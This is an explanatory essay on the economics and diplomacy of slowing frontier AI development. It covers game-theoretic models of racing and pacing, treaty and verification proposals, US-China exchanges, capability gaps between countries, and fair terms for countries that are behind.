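Two economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when profit-maximising firms would slow AI research to a safe pace without a government making them do it. Their model has two firms and works as follows:

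1. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds.
2. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
3. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is level with safety or behind it. Once the leader is ahead, disaster can strike at any time, and a larger distance never makes it less likely.
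4. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.
5. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

Each firm can see how capable the other is and respond. Safety falls behind their capabilities if both race, but keeps up if both pace themselves by advancing at speed g.

Suppose safety advances half as fast as the firms could (g = 0.5), α is 10% and β is 6%. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 − 6 = 4% a year. If both pace, profits grow by only 2% a year, but without any risk. Racing therefore brings two extra percentage points of growth in exchange for a yearly chance of losing everything, and the firms prefer it if that chance is below 2%. In general, joint pacing is at least as good for them as joint racing if

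effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

which here is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or 2% a year. The effective hazard is the constant yearly risk that would make racing worth as much to the firms as the actual risk does, since the actual risk may rise as they get further ahead of safety.

Above an effective hazard of 2%, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can bring that about alone. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of (1 − g)α = 0.5 × 0.10 = 5% a year, and the rival's progress cuts into its profits either way. Racing therefore remains the best reply to a racing rival, and so an equilibrium, until the effective hazard passes 5%.

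| Effective hazard in the example | Equilibrium | What an agreement has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Racing only | Enforcement |
| From 2% to 5% | Racing or pacing | A common signal that both sides trust |
| Above 5% | Pacing, but no longer racing | Little beyond visibility |

In the first region, unlike in the restraint game, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so they have no reason to want an agreement. But a hazard low enough for the firms to accept can still be high for everybody else. Two firms would still race at a hazard slightly below 2% a year, and a constant 2% a year gives about an 18% chance of a disaster within ten years. The model includes only the firms' lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of losses to society. Governments would therefore have to impose the limit on behalf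 of people outside the industry, with penalties large enough to outweigh the growth that the firms give up. Fudenberg and Koh also mention the harshest form of enforcement that others have proposed, in which the United States and China threaten to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres.

In the second region, the firms face the same kind of problem as countries supplying a weakest-link good. Each would pace if it trusted the other to pace. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leading firm slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing. The leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, which is enough to deter it from slowing down. A public start date, or evaluators whom both firms trust, could get them to pace together. The firms can also deter each other from breaking the agreed pace by threatening to race forever if either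 does.

In the third region, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival races, because its own speed determines the risk as long as it is ahead. But if safety has already fallen far behind, the leader would lose so much by waiting for it to catch up that it races anyway. Governments therefore cannot count on developers to slow down late in the race just because the danger has become obvious.

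Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.8% and 2%, and a constant hazard of 3% would move from the second region to the third. Funding safety research, a single-best-effort good, could therefore partly replace enforcement of limits on development, a mutual-restraint good.

### What hidden progress changes

Companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough only months later. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between when a firm makes progress and when that progress becomes public and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. With a one-year lag and g = 0.5, that lead equals half a year of development at full speed.

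The longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the hazard. In the example, with a discount rate of 8% a year, the limit is about seven months at a hazard of 2.1% and more than six years at 3%. These limits look long partly because the example's growth rates are low for the AI industry. If every rate in the example, including the hazard, were ten times higher, the limits would shrink to about three weeks and seven and a half months.

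Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive a lag of any length. But a lag also makes joint racing possible again at every level of risk, at least under the looser definition of equilibrium used for this case, so visibility still matters in the third region. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company.

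### Two firms, one known risk, one shared loss

The results depend on three simplifications, and each of them probably makes restraint look easier than it is.

When there are only two firms, each has one rival to watch. If a third firm overtook them, those two could no longer keep frontier capabilities from getting ahead of safety by pacing their own development.

The example also assumes that both firms know the risk. Suppose instead that one firm puts it at 3% a year and the other at 1%. At a discount rate of 8%, the second firm values both firms racing at 20 times its current annual profit, and both pacing at 16.7 times. It will therefore race, and the first firm will then race too, although it would have paced if its rival had shared its estimate of the risk.

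Finally, a disaster ruins both firms equally. A firm that expected to survive half of all disasters unharmed would treat a 3% hazard as roughly 1.5%, which is low enough for it to race.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments have more to lose than profits, which favours pacing, but they may also fear military defeat, which favours racing. The model does not establish which matters more, but it does show that whether each side gains by continuing depends on the size of the risk, so continuing is not always in their interest.

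### A model in which the size of the disaster does not matter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its scenario, two rivals race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all the cognitive work that people do. Whoever deploys first takes the whole prize, but if the system is misaligned, both suffer the same disaster.

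Suppose that deployment costs 10 and has a 50% chance of being safe, the prize is worth 100, and a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000 for each rival. The rival that deploys first can expect 50 − 500 − 10 = −460, and the other can expect −500. Going first is better by 40, so both rush to deploy although each expects a heavy loss. If the loss from a disaster were 2,000, they could expect −960 and −1,000. Going first would still be better by 40, because a rival's expected loss from a disaster is the same whether it goes first or second.

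Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes in which rivals deploy at an expected loss. In this example it covers every prize between 20 and 1,020, and a worse disaster widens it.

A disaster harms both rivals in both models, but the models differ crucially on whether holding back makes anyone safer. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given and compares going first with letting the rival go first, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down lowers the risk, and its rival can see this and slow down too. If each of Tan's rivals expected the other to wait for as long as it did, deploying would yield −460 and waiting 0, so neither would deploy. In Tan's model the winner also takes everything, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's the follower keeps earning profits and can catch up.

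Which assumption is more realistic may depend on the stage of the race. Companies that watch each other's releases and expect many more rounds of competition are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms. Tan's account seems more plausible for a final stage, in which a government believes that whoever deploys first will dominate for good. Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a disaster short of an existential one, will not stop the race. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the attack on Hugging Face forced his company to pause training, but this is only weak evidence against Tan's prediction, because a pause by one company falls far short of mutual restraint.

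The models also differ on the effects of letting rivals see each other's progress. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while neither side is close to AGI, but to make it more dangerous near the end, when a laggard that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system first. He would therefore combine verification with a guaranteed share of the prize for the loser. In his numerical example, that share would have to be about 49.5% to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two rivals combined. A treaty could promise such a share, but it is hard to see who would make the winner hand it over if winning brought the dominance that Tan assumes.

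### Proposals for slowing down

Under the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, auditors would examine any model whose training run exceeded a threshold of computing power, along with its developer's security and governance. The treaty would not ban any model outright, but a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

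Other proposals in the review go further. Some reserve development at the next level of computing power for a joint international laboratory, and a few ban it above a third level. One draft treaty sets these two limits at 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

A conditional treaty requires a smaller sacrifice from developers than a fixed cap, which should make it easier to accept, but it depends entirely on the audits. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the British institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty therefore needs a rule for uncertain cases. Most runs will probably continue if auditors must prove danger to stop them, but many may not if developers must prove safety. A government that distrusts the auditors will care more about this rule than about the threshold.

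In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Fudenberg and Koh later counted 1,386. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no single company or country can slow down alone.

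Asking for ways to verify compliance is a modest request, and a sensible one whether limits are enforced or voluntary. An enforced limit requires tools for detecting breaches, and a voluntary one requires some way for participants to show rivals that they are keeping it.

In a letter of 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three US state AI safety laws called on developers to agree immediately on a framework for pacing AI development (New York State Assembly, 2026).

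Eight days later, Anthropic's chief executive set out a plan of his own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether it follows its stated practices, and report incidents.
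2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with China.

The first step would shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and it costs a company fairly little. Amodei believes it would also make voluntary standards easier to verify. The second step needs help from governments. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

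Step three of Amodei's plan is in tension with the rest. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that a slowdown does not let it overtake the United States. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, by contrast, both firms hold back only after the follower has raced to catch up. The restrictions may be justified on security grounds, but they give China less reason to join.

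Fudenberg and Koh cite critics of pacing itself, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The concern is reasonable, because a company at the frontier gains if a limit also stops its challengers. But it is a stronger reason to keep companies from writing the limit than to reject any limit. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

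### How Washington and Beijing replied

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and saying that all parties should work together on AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Both objected to the attempt to contain China. Neither reply, as reported, rules out or proposes a limit that treats China and the United States alike.

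President Trump rejected the slowdown itself. In September he said the demands for his administration to intervene were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* also quotes him as saying that AI is "almost completely good" but has some bad elements that require care. Xi called for closer coordination on safety and wanted AI to stay under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

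If Trump means what he says, he thinks the hazard is low. His government then believes it is in the model's first region, where racing is better for both sides, and a trusted signal from China would not persuade it to slow down. Evidence that changed its view of the risk might do more than a better-drafted treaty.

The official talks between the United States and China do not cover limits on development. The White House says their purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's aims for the talks included preventing misunderstandings and sharing good practice in testing (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After the Shenzhen meeting, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before that meeting, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including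 those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

### What verification would have to observe

Even if two governments both wanted to hold back AI development, each would need to know that the other was doing so. What they have to observe depends on what they have agreed to limit.

| What the agreement limits | What the other side has to observe | How a party could cheat |
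|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Where the advanced chips are, and how many operations each run uses | Train in an undeclared data centre, or do more of the work after the main training run |
| The speed of progress | How capable each developer's unreleased models are, month by month | Keep the best model away from the evaluators, or make it score badly |
| Training after a failed audit | The result, and whether the run has really stopped | Continue the run somewhere else |

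Computing power is the easiest of these to measure. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who call it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". But experts disagree about whether to count only the main training run or also later improvements and the computing power used to run the model. The threshold also goes out of date as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given model halved each year, then after three years an unchanged threshold would allow a model that originally required eight times that limit. Some proposals would review the threshold once a year, others every couple of months.

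Measuring the speed of progress requires access to a company's internal models. Evaluators embedded in the company could do this, but the method is new. Fudenberg and Koh cite an assessment of companies' internal AI agents that METR published in May 2026 and described as a pilot. An evaluator inside one company would also learn nothing about a secret government project. Between rival states, inspectors would have to establish that no such project exists, and the host state might refuse to admit them if they would learn too much about its declared data centres.

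The letter's signatories, many of whom would have to work under such a limit, wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately. A treaty that capped development today would probably belong in the bottom row of the table of instruments, where parties gain by cheating and others cannot reliably detect it. Governments that want a limit later could start with duties that others can check now, such as declaring large data centres, reporting large training runs and admitting evaluators to the companies that carry them out.

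## When developers' capabilities differ widely

The United States and China are well ahead of everyone else in AI, whereas the restraint game and most of the other examples treated countries as identical. Reporting duties and inspections would fall mainly on the few countries whose developers are capable enough to worry the rest. A leading country may have good reason to act without any agreement, and one far behind may not need to do anything yet.

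### A country that pays for everyone

A group is "privileged", in Olson's sense, if at least one member gains enough from a public good to pay for it alone. Suppose safety research comes in units that cost 5 each. The first unit is worth 10 to a leading country, and further units are worth 8, 6, 4 and 2, so it buys three. Two smaller countries value the same units at 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0. Each would buy one unit if nobody else bought any. But once the leading country has bought three, a fourth is worth only 1 to each of them, so they buy nothing.

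In *collective action*, Olson (2008) called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". He saw it in military alliances, international organisations and cartels. Smaller members usually contribute something, though, when part of the good benefits only them.

The leader also buys slightly too little. A fourth unit would be worth 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 to the three countries together and cost 5, but no country would buy it alone. If the two smaller countries paid 0.75 each, the leader would pay 3.5 for something worth 4 to it. An agreement to share the cost would add only 1 to the net gain of 33 that the countries already get from the first three units.

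In a group of ten identical members, a member that acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit, and in a group of a million it gets a millionth. Two or three leading AI powers would each get a large share.

Olson's examples include firms in the same industry lobbying for a tax break that would benefit them all. Leading AI powers share an interest in avoiding a disaster, but each also wants to be ahead. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a country with advanced AI and no such rivalry could act as a "safety entrepreneur", though they note that the most capable states are currently competitors.

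### The restraint game with unequal countries

In the original restraint game, a country that broke out gained 4 and harmed each of the three countries, including itself, by 3. The harm probably depends on how capable that country is, so the table varies the harm, and the last row also changes the gain.

| Who breaks out | Its gain | Harm to each country | Total harm | Its own net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
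| The leader | 4 | 8 | 24 | −4 |
| A laggard far behind | 4 | 1 | 3 | +3 |
| The same laggard, more capable | 4 | 3 | 9 | +1 |
| A leader with more to win | 12 | 8 | 24 | +4 |

The leader in the first row holds back without being asked, because breaking out would lower its payoff by 4. The other two countries benefit from its restraint without giving anything in return.

A developer far behind the other two does break out, but each of them loses only 1 as a result. They would have to pay it at least 3 to hold back, which is more than the 2 they would save between them, so they are better off not paying.

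The laggard then improves until its breakout harms each country, itself included, by 3. Its benefit from breaking out is still 4, so it gains 1 overall, while the other two countries lose 6 between them. They could offer it 2 to hold back, and all three would be better off, so a binding agreement is now useful.

In general, an agreement is worth negotiating if a country's gain from breaking out is larger than the harm it would suffer but smaller than the total harm to all countries. With a gain of 4 and three countries, the harm to each must be between 1.33 and 4.

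The last row shows the risk of relying on the leader. A more capable model can be more dangerous, but it can also bring larger profits and a greater military advantage. If the leader's gain rises to 12, the leader breaks out too, and the total harm is 24. A capability gap therefore helps only if the leader's gain grows more slowly than the harm it would suffer.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Its model treats the winner's advantage and the danger as separate variables, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A government that thinks the danger is small may disagree that a moratorium is in its interest.

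### How a gap changes each safety good

The leader is best placed to supply **safety research**, since it has the strongest models to study and the most to lose if they fail. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even unilateral research could make every country's practices safer. But that happens only if the leader shares the results, and it may withhold methods that also raise capabilities. Sharing a safety method does little good while rivals are far behind, because their models are not very dangerous. As rivals catch up, sharing does more good, but the leader also has more reason to refuse. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could pass on the main safety principles while withholding sensitive details.

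A leading developer can often impose its own evaluation standards, because the others would rather adopt its method than keep separate ones. Developers would then have a common test sooner and without negotiation, but the test might leave out dangers that matter less to the leader.

The most informative incidents are likely to happen at a few companies, because new kinds of failure tend to appear first in the most capable models. This can break up the club of six developers described earlier, in which each developer lost 5 by publishing a report. Suppose the leading developer's report is worth 6 to each of the other five, while any other report is worth only 1 to each reader. If all six take part, the leader gains 5 from reading the others' reports and loses 5 by publishing its own, so it has no reason to join. Each of the others gains 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. If the leader stays out, each of the others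 gets 4 − 5 = −1, and the club collapses.

The other five developers could each pay the leader 1 to join, which would leave everyone better off. A law requiring the leader to report would also work, and only the leader's home country would have to pass it.

For **misuse controls**, the developer with the weakest safeguards matters only if its model is above the danger threshold. In the example of five models, the one that refused half of harmful requests mattered because it was capable enough to help. While only one developer is above the threshold, its safeguards determine most of the risk, and its own government can regulate them. Each additional developer that crosses the threshold also needs safeguards that work, so a task for one or two governments can become a weaker-link problem involving many.

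**Limits on development** need the fewest parties. If only two countries can build the most dangerous models, a treaty between them is enough for now. But those two also have the most to gain by beating each other. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the incentives to sign may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next one.

### How long a lead lasts

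In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier, in line with UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months for cyber skills. These estimates compare published models, so they leave out models that companies keep for internal use. They also do not measure the gap between China and the United States, since each country's best models may not be open-weight.

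If two developers both keep advancing, one can stay a few months ahead of the other for years, but it will have each new capability to itself for only those few months. A government that relies on its companies' lead to keep a dangerous capability out of other hands therefore has little time, even if they never lose that lead.

If the leader stops, the gap closes more slowly than the number of months suggests, at least when followers learn much of what they know from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formula for the time a follower needs to catch a leader that has halted:

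T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

G is the gap in capability between the leader and the follower, a is what the follower gains each month from its own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. Suppose G is 10, a is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. The follower at first gains 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.5 a month. If the leader had been advancing at that same rate, it is 10 / 1.5 = 6.7 months ahead. Once the leader stops, the follower needs 11 months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap shrinks.

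In Gan's main scenario, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29%, and if the follower pauses as well, it falls to 27%. The leader's pause provides nearly all the benefit, so this is another example of Olson's privileged group. But the leader cannot pause alone for longer than 12 months without being overtaken, whereas a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%.

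These percentages are illustrative. Gan takes the six-month lag and the basic level of risk from another group's scenario, and assumes that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the final stage of development. If the follower continues its own dangerous development after that, the 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79%.

More importantly, Gan argues that a joint pause becomes harder to police over time, even if nobody cheats. Computing power keeps growing, so a follower that secretly broke the pause later would catch up faster, leaving the leader less time to detect the breach. A follower that broke the pause at the start would need 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

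In Gan's example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country. Breaking out is worth 3.2 if it goes undetected and 1.0 if the other side detects it in time. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. But achieving that chance in less time takes more intensive monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating. Halving the monitoring cost would extend the agreement to almost 32 months. If the agreement also required both countries to do equal safety research, cooperation would be worth more and could last about 25 months at the original cost.

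A gap also makes an agreement easier to police. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's original cost the agreement could never start. This is a reason to negotiate a limit before the two countries become nearly equal, although 19 months is well short of the five-year pause in one proposal Gan tests.

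### What rivals know about each other

Whether a gap makes rivals more careful also depends on what they know about it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a dangerous military technology.

1. Each state has a capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is k = x − s.
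2. The state with the better performance is more likely to win. The first state's chance is e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where m measures how decisive a small lead is.
3. The winner uses the technology. This goes well with probability s and causes a disaster for both with probability 1 − s.
4. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster 0. If the rival wins safely, a state gets 1 − η, where η is the enmity between the two.

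If both states know each other's capability and the slightest lead decides the race, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by the enmity, η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead can be completely safe. At a gap of 0.45 it accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and at 0.09 a 90% chance. The laggard reduces its safety level to catch up, and the leader has to reduce its own enough to stay ahead.

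Openness therefore leads states to take fewer risks if they discover they are far apart, and more if they discover they are close. If each knows only its own capability, a weak state will probably assume that it is behind and take more risks, even if its rival is no stronger. In the main simulation, openness was safer unless m exceeded about 6, the value at which a lead of 0.1 in performance wins about 65% of the time.

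Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War history. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was behind and built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented some of the build-up. In the space race, by contrast, the public launch of Sputnik showed that the two countries were close, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. Both episodes have other possible explanations, so they are weak tests of the model.

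For AI, the result supports sharing information about capabilities early, while progress is uncertain and a small lead is unlikely to decide the outcome. This is consistent with Tan's prediction that monitoring makes a race less intense at first but can intensify it near the end.

A wide gap may be less reassuring when the rivals are bitter enemies. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap makes a race safer if enmity is low but more dangerous if it is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A government that expects to be dominated if it loses has less reason to wait.

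*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, riskier kind, without knowing exactly when the race would end. Falling behind led players to choose the riskier kind more often. The players were individuals in a simple game, so the result is weak evidence of how a government with advisers and voters would act, but it suggests that the side falling behind needs at least as much attention as the leader.

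One response is for the leader to offer the laggard something in return for leaving the race. *The IAEA Solution* describes a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) summarises a finding by Stafford and Trager that the leader has an incentive to offer this if the laggard is far enough behind. A close rival would presumably want more, and might use the shared discoveries to overtake the leader.

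### A few members now or everyone later

Negotiations take much longer than four to seven months. According to The Indian Express, UN experts on cyberattacks first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to agree on 11 voluntary norms. The next round deadlocked in 2017. The General Assembly then set up two groups, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States, and in 2021 both reaffirmed the same 11 norms. A capability that was exclusive when the experts first met would have spread long before they agreed on the norms. Governments can move faster after a shock, as they did on nuclear accidents after Chernobyl, but policymakers should not count on one.

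A treaty should therefore apply to any model above a capability threshold, whoever builds it, rather than list the companies that are dangerous today. It should also let a technical body revise the threshold.

Governments also have to decide whether to wait for a universal agreement. Suppose AI development creates 10 units of risk a year, and an agreement removes all the risk its members cause. The leading countries can reach an agreement among themselves by the end of the first year. It removes 8 units in the second year and one unit less each year after that, as other countries catch up. A universal agreement takes eight years to negotiate and then removes all 10 units each year.

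| Choice | Risk removed over ten years, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Universal agreement only | 20 |
| Agreement among the leaders only | 36 |
| Leaders first, everyone from the ninth year | 55 |

Starting small is clearly better here if it does not delay the universal agreement. If it delays that agreement beyond the tenth year, the total falls back to 36, and by then the leaders' agreement removes nothing. The excluded countries might well refuse to join a text they did not help write.

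The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a small group may gain from contributing to a shared good even if nobody else does. But to get others to join, the group needs something it can withhold from them, as the Montreal Protocol's members could withhold trade.

The countries that agree to a treaty most easily may not be the ones whose behaviour most needs to change. Arce and Sandler report that countries with similar interests find it easier to agree, citing the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur pollution. Most of its signatories had already made the required 30% cut or were well on the way, and on average two-thirds of the cut had happened before negotiators wrote the treaty. By contrast, the first countries to ratify the Montreal Protocol included the major producers and consumers of the chemicals it controlled.

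By that standard, a limit on AI development has to start with the United States and China, however little they have in common. *The Closing Window* (2026) prioritises diplomacy between them and suggests they begin by exchanging the locations of major data centres and updates on their internal capabilities. This would help each judge whether the other was approaching dangerous capabilities, and help prepare for verification.

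The twenty countries that called for human control of AI include Germany, Canada, South Africa and Singapore, but not the United States, China or India. The Indian Express column argues that such middle powers should build an arrangement that the United States and China can join later, and warns that a Western club would invite a rival Chinese bloc. That approach could work for tests and incident-reporting formats, which are useful to whoever adopts them. The middle powers could also use their combined markets to press for safeguards. But they cannot commit the United States and China, which have the frontier developers, to restraint.

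### Fair terms for the countries behind

Under the climate principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities," the countries that did the most to cause the problem have the heaviest obligations. An AI rule that applies only above the danger threshold already places most obligations on the leading developers and few on everyone else.

Many governments will still suspect that safety rules preserve the leaders' advantage. Blomquist and colleagues cite postcolonial critics of climate policy, who argue that apparently neutral agreements can be a means of economic control. These critics say such agreements can impose the same duties on every country, in the name of a global public good, for a problem that a few countries created. China presents AI as a development right, according to The Indian Express, a position that many developing countries find attractive.

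Whether a limit locks in the leaders' advantage depends on its form. Suppose the leader's capability is 100 and a follower's is 70. If both freeze, the follower stays 30 behind for as long as the agreement lasts. A common ceiling of 110 would stop the leader first and let the follower catch up. The ceiling is fairer to the follower, but the leader loses its advantage and, according to Gan's analysis, the two become nearly equal and harder to monitor. A freeze is easier for the leader to accept but gives the follower more reason to cheat.

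Unequal stakes also weaken an agreement. In Gan's model, if the leader would win 55% rather than 50% of the strategic control in an open race, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement lasts about 11 months instead of 19. The leader therefore has a selfish reason to offer the follower better terms.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a precedent for such terms. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build a bomb, did not think a race was worth the risk. But the treaty also committed the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, and many other members complain that those powers have not done enough. A similar bargain over AI would be hard to defend if it set precise duties only for the followers.

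For AI, the obvious offer is access. The Indian Express column advises India to accept oversight on condition that it gets equitable access to computing power and models. In the unequal restraint game, the more capable laggard gained only 1 by breaking out, so access worth 2 to it would be enough to prevent that. If the laggard broke its promise, the leaders could cut off access to computers in their own data centres, but they could not withdraw chips already delivered or weights already published. But the laggard fears this dependence. A compromise might put some of the computers under a jointly run body, with rules set in advance for when it may refuse service.

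Fairness can also require more rules for the leaders. An accident abroad could harm people in countries with no frontier developers, who had no say in the risk. According to research that Blomquist and colleagues cite, powerful states in the Paris climate negotiations pushed to reduce the legally binding duties and transparency measures that mattered most to small, vulnerable states. Countries without frontier developers may want seats in an AI agreement mainly to stop the leaders from exempting themselves, and a right to see the leaders' audit results could help them more than an exemption from duties that would hardly apply to them.
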